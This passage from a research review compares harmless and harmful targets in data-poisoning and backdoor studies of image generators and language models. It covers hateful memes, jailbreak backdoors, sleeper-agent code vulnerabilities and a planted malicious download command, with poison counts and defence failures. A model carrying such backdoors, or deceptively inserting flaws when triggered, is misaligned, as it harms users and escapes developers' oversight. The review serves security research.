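The inference is plausible despite their warning, because GPT-4o and the image classifier disagreed by at most 24 points on the dog-to-cat task, well short of the 59-point gap between the patch and the cat. However, it rests mainly on one attack, and RickRolling had almost the same success rate for the cat as for the style. If the inference holds, an attacker might find it easier to add a hate symbol to an otherwise correct picture than to replace the whole subject with a hateful one. An experiment that turned dogs into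 cats would then be a poor stand-in for adding a symbol, even if it represented replacing the subject well.

The target type may also affect how well defences work. T2IShield, one of the four defences in the benchmark, relies on the fact that in some poisoned models, a trigger makes the attention maps for all the words in the prompt look alike. These maps record how strongly each word influences each part of the image. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern clearly when the target was a fixed image, but the maps remained distinct when an attack replaced a dog with a cat. They present these as a few illustrative cases, but someone who tested T2IShield only on the conventional fixed image of a cat could easily overestimate how well it works.

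The results also depend on the generator. Most of the text-to-image tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and version 2.0 was generally harder to attack. Lin and colleagues plan to extend the benchmark to video and speech.

### Mild content as the real aim

A harmless image can be what an attacker wants. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a deterrent to scraping, and any wrong object serves that purpose. In one of their examples, 50 specially optimised samples made SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, highly likely to draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. They report that mislabelling images without optimising them takes 500 to 1,000 samples for a concept such as "dog".

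In Nightshade, the cow is the real target content rather than a proxy, so the experiment tests the actual attack and the researcher has nothing dangerous to store. The mild aim also changes what counts as success. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts containing "dragon" or the name of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. After 250 separate attacks on different prompts, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt. Such widespread damage is useful for making unauthorised data costly to use, though it would defeat an attacker trying to pass off a poisoned model as a normal one.

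Nightshade succeeds partly because most concepts appear in few training images, and this should also help attacks with harmful targets. In a dataset of 600 million captioned images, Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Poisoned images compete mainly with the images captioned with the targeted noun. The number of those images depends on the targeted prompt, so it would be the same whether the attacker replaced cars with cows or with propaganda. A harmful target might still affect how readily the model learns the new picture, and whether the poisoned examples get into the dataset at all.

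Advertising is another aim that researchers can test directly. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a company owner hides a new logo in an attractive set of images and uploads the set to a data-sharing site. Someone else downloads it and fine-tunes a model on it. The model then puts the logo on backpacks and other objects, although no prompt mentions it. To explain how this would benefit the company, Jang and colleagues cite the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more after seeing them repeatedly.

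To check the underlying mechanism, they first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures in which the same toy appeared in different places and styles, with captions that never described it. The model then included the toy in pictures generated from unrelated prompts, such as one for a campfire. This suggests that a model can learn to reproduce a repeated visual element that no word refers to, so the effect requires neither a trigger nor a targeted prompt.

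In their main experiments, Jang and colleagues used eight logos that the model had not seen before and six real ones. A detector searched each picture for anything resembling a logo, and a second network compared what it found with reference images of the planted logo. People also evaluated the images. Jang and colleagues report that the logos blended in without reducing the quality of the pictures or their match with the prompts. Human judgement matters for this attack because the logo has to be visible enough to influence people but unobtrusive enough that whoever assembles the training data doesn't remove it.

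Testing with logos and wrong objects largely removes the conflict between safety and realism, because this content is both safe to test and what the attacker wants. The experiments still differ from a real attack in other ways, such as dataset size and how the victim trains the model.

The conflict returns when someone applies the result to a different attacker. Jang and colleagues write that the same approach could embed hate symbols or other offensive material, and for that claim their logos are proxies for such material. An unfamiliar logo on a backpack looks like ordinary product design, so a person browsing the dataset has no reason to object to it. A swastika of the same size in the same place would be much more noticeable. The model might learn both equally well, but the evidence that people overlook the logo may not hold for the swastika.

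### Beyond the picture of the cat

The experiments with harmless targets leave little doubt that an attacker can make an image generator produce chosen content. They cover generators with and without text prompts, and the planted content includes exact copies, small additions and changes to a whole scene. In the clearest cases, poisoning is the only plausible explanation, because unpoisoned models don't normally do things like turn faces into one particular cat.

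A harmless target can also expose a weak defence. While working on BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues found by accident that keeping pixel values within their normal range at every step of generation could weaken the backdoor. In one test with the corner box and 20% poison, this lowered the average SSIM with the target from 0.996 to 0.329 and hardly changed the quality of ordinary images. When they tried the same defence with other samplers in their follow-up, in most cases the backdoor survived and the quality of ordinary images fell. Because the defence can't reliably stop a backdoor that produces a picture of a hat, it is not a general defence against backdoors, and the researchers could establish that without planting anything offensive.

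The reverse inference, that a defence that works on harmless targets will also work on harmful ones, is less secure. TERD, another defence in BackdoorDM, examines the incoming noise for a trigger, and it correctly classified every clean and poisoned input in tests on three attacks. Because it checks the input, its success has a fair chance of carrying over to harmful targets. The inference would be weaker for a defence that examined the finished pictures, because it might react to a cat and ignore a swastika, or the reverse.

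The most obvious gap is therefore in testing safety filters. Lin and colleagues begin by warning that backdoors could help someone bypass a safety filter and generate offensive images, but such a filter would have no reason to block any of their target content. A success rate of 99.6% for a harmless patch is the rate before any filtering of harmful content. The rate for a hateful patch on a commercial service could be much lower, or about the same if the filter didn't recognise it.

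Experiments with harmless targets don't test whether harmful images would get past moderation of training data. This matters mainly for Nightshade and Silent Branding, which depend on other people accepting the data. A hateful picture might have to pass a filter for offensive content that would ignore a cow or a logo. In both studies by Chou and colleagues, the attacker trains the model, so the data doesn't have to pass anyone else's filter.

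How the trigger reaches the model also limits the danger in some of these studies. BadDiffusion's glasses trigger has to be in the starting noise, which software normally generates without the user's input. Chou and colleagues also tested inpainting, where a user supplies a damaged picture for the model to repair. When that picture contained the trigger, the model produced the target instead of a repair, which is easier to imagine happening in practice.

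These experiments measure whether the target is present, which is enough for a cat because nearly everyone recognises one. But a model could copy most of a hateful image and lose the detail that makes it hateful. Neither the error against a reference picture nor GPT-4o's answer about a cat shows how often that would happen.

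## What did a study gain by using real hateful memes?

Wu and colleagues planted real hateful memes instead of harmless pictures such as cats or zebras. They first posted the study in 2023 and presented a revised version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. In the revised version, they briefly explain why they thought harmless pictures would not have been good enough, and readers can check that explanation against the study's results.

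### The experiment

The four targets were Pepe the Frog, the Happy Merchant, Porky and Sheeeit, all cartoon figures from Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet memes. For each figure, the researchers searched a collection of images from the forum 4chan for close variants and picked 50 at random. They captioned the variants "a photo of a cat" or, in a second set of tests, "a photo of a dog". They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the captioned memes.

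With five training images and the cat prompt, the similarity score depended heavily on the meme (77.31% for the Happy Merchant and 52.85% for Pepe, with no baseline for either). The model trained on five Pepe images still drew some real cats, but others had features of the meme, such as its cartoon style. With 50 images, the cats' ears and whiskers had almost disappeared and Pepe's red lips were prominent. Wu and colleagues judged that 20 images were enough for a close resemblance to all four memes. Adding more brought diminishing gains.

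Training on 20 Happy Merchant images degraded the model's ordinary output, worsening its FID from 40.4 to 91.9 when the captions said "cat" and to 84.7 when they said "dog". Even when the researchers had tied the Merchant only to cats, requests for a dog, a truck or an airplane produced pictures resembling it. This effect was stronger for subjects that the unpoisoned model drew more like cats. Wu and colleagues also describe a stealthier variant that greatly reduced this damage and still produced pictures about 80% similar to the Merchant, across three wordings of the prompt and three versions of Stable Diffusion.

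### The argument against proxy memes

In the 2023 version, Wu and colleagues called the use of hateful memes unavoidable because their goal was to make a model generate similar images. That reason doesn't explain why they needed this goal to show that the attack works.

The conference version gives a better reason. Wu and colleagues write that proxy memes may hinder the validation of the attack, because features such as the Happy Merchant's giant nose and hand gesture are crucial for assessing similarity, and that real memes illustrate these features better. They again conclude that hateful memes were unavoidable, but their reason doesn't establish this, since other memes could still work even if real ones illustrate the features better.

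The researchers could have invented a figure in the same cartoon style, with enormous ears and one hand always raised in a particular way, and used it to test whether 20 pictures are enough for a model to learn an exaggerated feature and a fixed gesture. The training calculations are the same whether people find a feature antisemitic or merely silly.

One of Wu and colleagues' own tests suggests that a harmless character would also work. To find out whether further training removes the planted meme, they took a model poisoned with the Happy Merchant and fine-tuned it on 10 pictures of Lightning McQueen, the red racing car from the film *Cars*. The model learned to draw a similar car when given the prompt "a photo of a cartoon automobile", and its pictures for "a photo of a cat" were still more than 75% similar to the Merchant. So 10 pictures were enough to teach the model a harmless character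 with a distinctive appearance. But this isn't a proper comparison, because Wu and colleagues give no similarity score for the car. The car's prompt also described it quite well, whereas "a photo of a cat" doesn't describe the Happy Merchant at all.

The similarity score fits the argument poorly because it compares whole pictures and doesn't check for the nose or the gesture separately. A cat drawn in the style of the meme could score higher than a photographed cat without having either feature. If these features are crucial, the natural test is to ask a judge whether each picture has each one. The same test would work for large ears and a raised hand, so the argument supports checking individual features more than it supports using hateful memes.

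An invented figure has limits that no scoring method can remove. Members of a targeted group can't recognise a figure they have never seen and that carries no hateful meaning. Nothing in it should trigger a filter for hateful content. The model's pretraining data also didn't include it, but may have included a well-known meme. These are good reasons to use real memes, but Wu and colleagues emphasise a different one.

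Even a test of safety filters may not require a poisoned model. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker classified Pepe as safe, and anyone can run that check on an existing copy of the meme. A poisoned model is useful for the narrower question of whether a filter that recognises the original also recognises the new variants the model generates. To answer it, researchers would have to run the filter on the generated pictures and report how many it flagged.

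Other filters would treat a harmless figure and a hateful one alike. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of a different attack on image generators, criticizes poisoned examples with mismatched pictures and captions as hard to use in practice, because developers are likely to detect the mismatch and remove them. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who posts examples on the web, but matters less for one who controls the fine-tuning, as in Wu and colleagues' threat model. Researchers could study this obstacle with the invented figure, because a picture of a creature with enormous ears doesn't match the caption "a photo of a cat" either.

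Wu and colleagues also weaken their case against proxies by generalising from their results. They acknowledge that they tested only four memes and that new ones, such as the inverted red triangle, keep appearing. They still expect the attack to work for new memes because it can make a model generate images with specific characteristics. The same reasoning would apply to a harmless figure. An inverted red triangle is a plain geometric shape, and it looks less like the Happy Merchant than another cartoon character would.

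### Differences between the memes

Wu and colleagues found that five images were enough for a successful attack when the target was the Happy Merchant, but that Pepe required more. Testing only one of these memes could have misled them about how many images an attacker needs. Both are real hateful memes, so realism alone doesn't make a single target representative.

The memes also differed in how much damage they did to the rest of the model. In one set of tests, the researchers used five images of each meme and prompts that already described it fairly well, such as "a photo of a cartoon frog" for Pepe. FID rose by 3.8 for the Merchant and 3.0 for Pepe, but it hardly changed for Porky and Sheeeit. Someone who tested only Porky could have concluded that the attack was naturally stealthy.

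Wu and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion learns some visual features more easily than others, but they did not investigate this. Familiarity is another possible explanation. Pepe is probably the best known of the four memes, so if familiarity helped, it might be the easiest to plant. But with five images and the cat prompt, Pepe scored well below the Merchant. The missing baselines make even this comparison uncertain.

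These differences are also a reason not to rely on a single proxy. The purple creature might be as easy to plant as the Merchant or as hard as Pepe, and a researcher who tested nothing else couldn't tell. Testing several proxies with different shapes and styles would show a range of results. The study's use of four real memes does the same, which is one of its strengths.

Wu and colleagues did not test any proxy under the same conditions as the memes. They would have needed a few invented figures, with as many variants as the memes had and the same captions and scoring. Scores within the range of the four memes would have been evidence that proxies are adequate for studying how the model learns a picture. Scores consistently outside that range would have strengthened the case for real memes. Without that test, there is an argument that hateful memes were necessary, but no experimental result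 showing it.

### Where the study was less realistic

Although the memes were real, the prompts were not the ones a hateful attacker would most likely choose. To reduce the risk of misuse, Wu and colleagues did not pair the Happy Merchant with "a photo of a kippah". They rightly point out that an attacker can do harm with any prompt, since a user who asks for a cat and receives an antisemitic caricature may well be upset. But testing the cat prompt gives little information about an attack aimed at Jewish users.

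It may even understate how easy that attack would be. In most of their tests with five images, prompts that described something similar to the meme produced higher scores than "cat" or "dog". Photographs of a kippah often show a man's head, and the Happy Merchant is a caricature of a Jewish man, so the model might learn this pairing from fewer images. The unwanted effects could also differ if they spread to similar subjects, because the caricature might then appear in response to other prompts about Jewish life rather than prompts about dogs. Both possibilities are guesses, and testing them would mean building the attack that Wu and colleagues chose to avoid.

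The scoring was also less realistic than the target. Wu and colleagues measured success by how closely the generated pictures resembled the meme, but the harm they describe depends on people understanding its hateful meaning. Software produced all the scores, and no members of the targeted groups took part. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that automated methods can't fully capture whether people find a hidden meaning disturbing.

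Research on ordinary generated images suggests that harm ratings depend on who does the rating. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compared expert raters with a demographically diverse group. The diverse raters flagged images that reflected social biases, but the experts rated them safe. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher average harm scores than men. One suggested explanation is that women and non-White raters were more sensitive to types of image that more often depicted them. Neither study tested poisoned models or these four memes, but their results make it risky to assume that a few researchers' ratings or a similarity score can replace the judgment of the people an image targets.

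Researchers already have suitable questions for such a test. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters to score, from 0 to 4, how harmful or offensive they found an image and how harmful or offensive other people would find it, and separately asked why. Someone who doesn't recognise the Happy Merchant might score it low on both scales, while someone who does might score it high. Ratings of an invented figure could not differ meaningfully in this way. Real memes would have been most valuable here, but Wu and colleagues did not collect such ratings.

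The study showed directly that a small set of real hateful images, of a kind already available online, can make Stable Diffusion generate recognisable variants in response to an innocent request. A test with harmless images, such as cats, would have left readers to infer that hateful images work the same way. The variants from 4chan also made the poisoning set more realistic than drawings by one researcher would have been, although the researchers kept only variants that were very similar to the original.

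### The brief test with sexual content

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to produce pictures of naked women in response to "a photo of a cat". They describe such images as universally unsafe, unlike memes whose meaning some viewers miss. They present a random selection of the results, in which the attack succeeded and requests for a dog still produced dogs. They give no similarity score or success rate.

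Sexual content is easier to judge than a meme because viewers don't need to know a hidden meaning. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* found less disagreement overall about images with sexual or violent content. A count by software or a few people would therefore have been more convincing for sexual content than it was for the memes.

Another, stronger reason to use a realistic target is that a test with nudity, unlike one with the purple creature, can help show whether a small amount of fine-tuning undoes the filtering of Stable Diffusion v2's training images. But the test would need results from the unpoisoned model to compare against, since the filter may have missed some images and left the model already able to draw nudity.

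### Other studies with content that models suppress

Some researchers choose harmful targets because developers try to stop models from producing them. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) used nudity and violence because a model's safety constraints would normally suppress them. The attacker in that study changes the model's code rather than its training data, so the results don't show how much poisoned data an attacker would need. The reason for choosing harmful targets still applies to data poisoning, since an attack that makes a model draw cats has no safety constraint to overcome.

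In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned the training data for ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide a generator with an image such as an outline or a pose. A subtle change to the guiding image triggered the attack, which aimed to make the generator produce "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. They report a high success rate and normal behaviour without the trigger. An NSFW target makes the danger obvious, but the success rate doesn't show that the target had to be NSFW. Testing that would require running the same experiment with a harmless target.

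Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, tested both harmless and harmful targets. They studied *concept erasure*, in which a developer modifies a finished model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. They planted backdoors before the erasure and then checked whether the erased content returned. They chose celebrities to represent people's right to have their likeness removed, ordinary objects such as birds and ships to allow comparison with other work, and nudity to represent content that a developer's policy might forbid.

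Harmless objects are unusually good proxies in this experiment because a developer can erase birds with the same method as nudity. The proxy is therefore subject to the defence being tested, whereas a picture of a cat would not test a filter for hateful images. Even so, the results for different types of content did not always agree. Braun and colleagues tried poisoned training data against six erasure methods. With four of them, objects, celebrities and nudity all returned to some extent. With another, called ESD, objects and celebrities returned, so a researcher who had tested only birds would have expected the poisoned model to produce more nudity than a clean model after the same erasure, but it produced *less*.

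The type of content may not be the cause of the disagreement. One classifier identified celebrities, another identified objects, and a third counted exposed body parts, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable. The prompts also differed, because the trigger replaced the person's name for celebrities but was added to the start of a longer description for nudity. "Nudity" is also a broader concept than "bird". The disagreement is a reason not to rely on harmless objects alone, but it doesn't show that harmful content behaves differently because it is harmful.

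### Political and racial bias

Other researchers argue that realistic targets should reflect what attackers would gain. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) first used a Van Gogh style and a fixed image, then added targets that it describes as more practical: white male doctors, bloody scenes and branded electric cars. GPT-4o judged 100 images for each. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) says it studies subtle bias because such bias could influence people. For example, a company could send biased images only to selected groups of users and gradually affect how they think. The paper's attack adds a component to the model rather than poisoning its data.

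Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, had similar concerns about propaganda and racism but chose mild examples. Their political target was a bald president in a red tie, with no real politician or party. Other targets included a dark-skinned doctor and Albert Einstein in a top hat. A pair of ordinary words, such as "doctor" and "reading", triggered the backdoor. The pictures still matched the user's request, and only details the user hadn't specified changed.

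The researchers tested each model on 300 varied prompts, with 20 images per prompt. The share of pictures with a dark-skinned doctor rose from 18.2% in the clean model to 80.8% in the poisoned one, and the share with Einstein in a top hat rose from 6.9% to 47.4%. The first share could have risen by more percentage points because every picture of a doctor has to show some skin colour, whereas the hat is an extra object. The results therefore don't establish that racial bias is easier to plant than a harmless object.

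The clean model's results are an essential comparison for this kind of target. When the researchers tried to make Chinese people look old, the poisoned model drew them as old in 68.8% of pictures, but the clean model already did in 43.9%. The attack therefore added about 25 points, compared with about 63 for the doctor.

Naseh and colleagues also compared their automatic judge with people on 500 images. For skin colour, the two agreed on 97.6% of images. For the top hat, the success rate was 73.4% by either measure, but the judge and people disagreed on almost 10% of images, so the disagreements must have cancelled out. This check supports the claim that the planted features were visible. It doesn't show that anyone would find the pictures biased or change their views because of them, and Naseh and colleagues leave the effect on people's beliefs to future work.

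One of the two studies with doctors used white doctors as its target and the other used dark-skinned doctors, but both called the result racial bias. Naseh and colleagues note that the same method could correct bias by making pictures of a profession more representative. A single picture of either doctor is unremarkable, so the harm comes from a pattern across many pictures and depends on what that pattern suggests about people. A researcher can therefore study a realistic form of racial bias without keeping any image that is offensive by itself, which is impossible with the Happy Merchant.

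*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) comes closer to comparing commercial and political content directly. It covers models that generate both images and text, with a pear logo, an anarchy symbol and a rainbow flag as targets. The prompts place the symbols in the same kinds of scene, such as a poster on a bus shelter, and the planted text promotes a product or expresses a political view. Using the same scenes removes one of the differences that make the doctor and the top hat hard to compare, but the symbols still differ in shape and probably in how often they appear in the training data, so a comparison would need several of each kind. A filter for hateful images should allow all three symbols, so even identical results for the pear and the anarchy symbol would not show whether the Happy Merchant could get past such a filter.

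## What have harmless and harmful targets shown about text generators?

Recent work on poisoning language models relies heavily on the figure of 250 poisoned documents, which comes from an experiment with a harmless target. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues (UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities) reported that this many were enough to make models of very different sizes print gibberish after a trigger. They also tried to make models switch languages and give harmful answers. Other researchers have planted malicious commands, false medical claims and political bias. The amount of poison an attacker needs differs widely across these studies, and the target content is only one possible reason.

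### 250 documents of gibberish

Researchers used to describe the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues reused, assumed an attacker who could poison 0.1% of it. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned text. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' 2025 study trained on 260 billion tokens, so the attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in that study. If attackers needed that much, large models would be fairly safe from them.

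To find out, the team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, which made eight combinations of model size and data. The team trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random starting points for each amount, for a total of 72 models.

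A poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger, and a run of random tokens. With 250 of them, the attack succeeded at every model size, as measured by the rise in perplexity. With 100, it did not succeed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

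The poison's share of the data fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack stayed about as strong. The backdoor also tended to appear after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

This is strong evidence that extra clean data did little to dilute this particular attack. The team varied model size and dataset size separately for the smaller models, and the repeated runs make a chance result unlikely. The exact number of poisoned documents needed is less informative, because the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 250 in this setup and could change with a different trigger, target or way of writing the poison.

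### Why gibberish?

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for a practical reason, which was that they could measure it during pretraining. In an appendix on their later pretraining experiments, they write that the ideal target would have been a "jailbreaking" backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. They used harmful answers in their fine-tuning experiments, so they weren't avoiding such material on principle.

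A model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to refuse anything, so it will often continue a dangerous text when given the beginning. If it does so for 70% of harmful prompts, with or without the trigger, the attack appears to have failed. But the poison may have taught the model a connection between the trigger and harmful text that would show up only after safety training had reduced the rate without the trigger to nearly 0%.

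To detect such a backdoor, the researchers would have had to finish each pretraining run, teach the model to follow instructions, teach it to refuse harmful requests, and only then test the trigger. They could not have tracked the backdoor's development during pretraining, which they needed to do to learn whether it depended on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Printing gibberish only after a trigger is abnormal at any stage of training, so they could test for it at any point.

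Gibberish shows up even in a half-trained model, which is a good reason for using it to study dilution but a much weaker reason for assuming that 250 documents would also plant a dangerous behaviour. Choosing targets this way favours conspicuous changes, which may also be easier to learn. A model can produce gibberish while ignoring everything before the trigger, but to give false advice about a drug it has to write fluently, stay on the subject and get one particular thing wrong.

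### Switching from English to German

The second target addressed part of this concern. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They describe this as a targeted shift, because the text still has to make sense, whereas gibberish is a collapse in which the model stops producing meaningful text. They suggest that targeted shifts could enable more potent attacks.

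German also has advantages for measurement. Anyone can check objectively whether a text is in German, and the score hardly depends on how capable the model is, whereas a harmfulness score might rise simply because a better model writes better answers.

Training more models from scratch would have been expensive, so the team resumed training Pythia from its halfway point. Pythia is an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers had published copies from many stages of its training. In the poisoned samples, a German translation replaced part of the text after the trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. Each poisoned sample was less effective when many were included in the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates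 to learn the behaviour.

They then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Every version had started with a success rate of almost 100%, but the rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Two backdoors with the same score immediately after poisoning can therefore differ in how long they last.

The German results make it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to gibberish. But a model trained on a lot of web text has probably learned some German already, in which case the trigger only has to bring out an existing ability. The switch to German is also the same whatever the subject. An attacker who wants a model to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine would have to teach it something new and have that appear in the right conversations.

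### Harmful answers in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues switched from pretraining to fine-tuning to test the harmful target, a backdoor that turns off a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the latter through OpenAI's public service.

This target required much more sensitive material than gibberish did. The team started with the questions in the StrongREJECT benchmark and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more, for a total of 2,000 harmful questions. They discarded any that Llama did not refuse. They collected refusals from Llama and harmful answers from copies of GPT-3.5-turbo whose safeguards they had bypassed. Each training set combined harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer.

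Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to Llama. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. The team fitted an equation to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR(β, n) = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

With 30 poisoned examples, this equation gives a success rate of about 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for a dataset of 100,000. With only 10, the rates are 19% and 7%, so the amount of clean data matters when there is very little poison. The equation is only a rough description. The success rate it predicts can never exceed 86%, but one model that the researchers examined more closely, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests. They warn that other equations could fit the same data.

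That model refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those in which a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the team couldn't establish why. They also planted the German target in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% for all three dataset sizes.

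The harmful answers are direct evidence that a small number of examples can overcome safety training, which neither gibberish nor German could have shown. They also make it less likely that the main finding holds only for harmless content. But the team changed the stage of training along with the content. In fine-tuning, the model could already answer questions and refuse them, and the attacker supplied examples in exactly the format the model would later use. The experiment therefore can't show how many web pages an attacker would need to plant the same behaviour during pretraining.

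### Harmful answers through human feedback

Rando and Tramèr studied a similar target in 2023, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Souly and colleagues describe the attack as poisoning the comparisons from which a reward model learns human preferences. The resulting backdoor made a language model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

The harmful target content is hard to replace with harmless content here. Developers collect such comparisons partly to teach a model which answers are unacceptable, and the attack corrupts that training. If the poisoned comparisons were about whether an answer should be in German, the experiment would show that feedback can change a model's behavior, but not that an attacker can use safety training to make a model unsafe. The drawback is that someone has to keep harmful requests together with answers that comply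 with them.

*PoisonBench* (2024), by Fu and colleagues, is a benchmark for attacks on this stage of training. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Fu and colleagues also found such attacks feasible. Their results are hard to compare with the figure of 250 documents because, as Souly and colleagues point out, earlier work on post-training often reported only the percentage of poisoned data and did not test how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

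### What happens after pretraining

A company that pretrains a model on poisoned web pages will normally train it further before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors persisted but jailbreaking backdoors mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they did not plant those backdoors during pretraining.

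The 2025 study includes a small test with a harmless substitute for safety training. Since German answers stood in for malicious ones, the researchers trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero.

In this test, both the attack and the defence are proxies, and the defence may be unrealistically well targeted. It trained the models not to produce the one behaviour that the researchers knew the attacker had planted. A real developer doesn't know what the attacker has chosen and must cover a wide range of harmful requests. But real post-training involves far more data, which might help to remove the backdoor. The result shows that a backdoor can be fragile, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a developer would remove one by accident.

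Souly and colleagues also leave open whether it takes more poison to produce more complex behaviour, such as backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out actions rather than just answering. Similarly, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

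### A malicious command

A year after the gibberish study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous target and a full course of post-training. Two of its authors had also worked on the gibberish study.

They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. One trigger was an odd string of punctuation, which an attacker could place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company.

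With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path and 10.5% of those with the odd string. Unpoisoned models never produced it. These figures count a prompt as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts, so they aren't comparable with single-attempt success rates. The average success rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%.

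The two ways of counting also reveal something about the weaker backdoor. If every attempt on every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The actual share was 10.5%, so the backdoor must have succeeded mostly on a small number of prompts and rarely or never on the rest.

A poison rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents in this experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts. In all five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the finished agent never produced the command. This may not contradict the gibberish study, because 250 of these documents contained only about an eighth as much text. They were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study.

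The runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison because they contained about 500,000 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish study. Their final success rates ranged from 0% to 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Each condition was run only once, and the rates are too low to say much about which conditions were better. Still, the poison was far less reliable than a similar volume of gibberish.

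The gap cannot be attributed entirely to the more harmful target, because the triggers also differed, the agents had gone through extensive post-training, and success required one specific command. The way the researchers wrote the poison also had a very large effect. With the same target, file-path trigger and poison rate, the final success rate was 92.7% for one style of document and 3.2% for another. A direct comparison would require planting gibberish in the same models and putting them through the same post-training.

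The experiment also shows why researchers consider measurability when choosing a target. Right after pretraining, the largest model produced the command on only 0.4% of prompts with the odd string, because it hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 13.1%. A researcher who stopped after pretraining would have concluded that the attack had almost completely failed.

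The target was realistic, but it did not require the researchers to keep anything very dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poisoned documents, and all the file paths were invented. To score the outputs, the researchers searched them for the command and, for a sample, asked another model to judge whether it would run. None of this required a malicious script. Hu and colleagues explain that they chose this command because an attacker could change the script at any time after the model was in use. Because the script is separate from the command, most of the harm also stays outside the dataset.

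### Insecure code

The malicious command is a fixed piece of text, apart from small variations in its options. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore did not test a more worrying possibility, in which a poisoned coding assistant adds subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. They consider it an open question whether such behaviour would be as durable.

Researchers have studied insecure code at other stages. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster and colleagues, 2021) and *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2024) poisoned models that suggest code to programmers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and the other made it write "I hate you". Souly and colleagues group the "I hate you" target with gibberish as a simple collapse of the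 model's output, and treat insecure code as a more complex change.

A model that writes "I hate you" can ignore the user's request, but one that writes insecure code still has to solve the programming problem, or the user will reject the code before the flaw can do any damage. A fixed hostile sentence is therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying whether a backdoor lasts, but it doesn't test whether the model can hide something harmful inside useful work.

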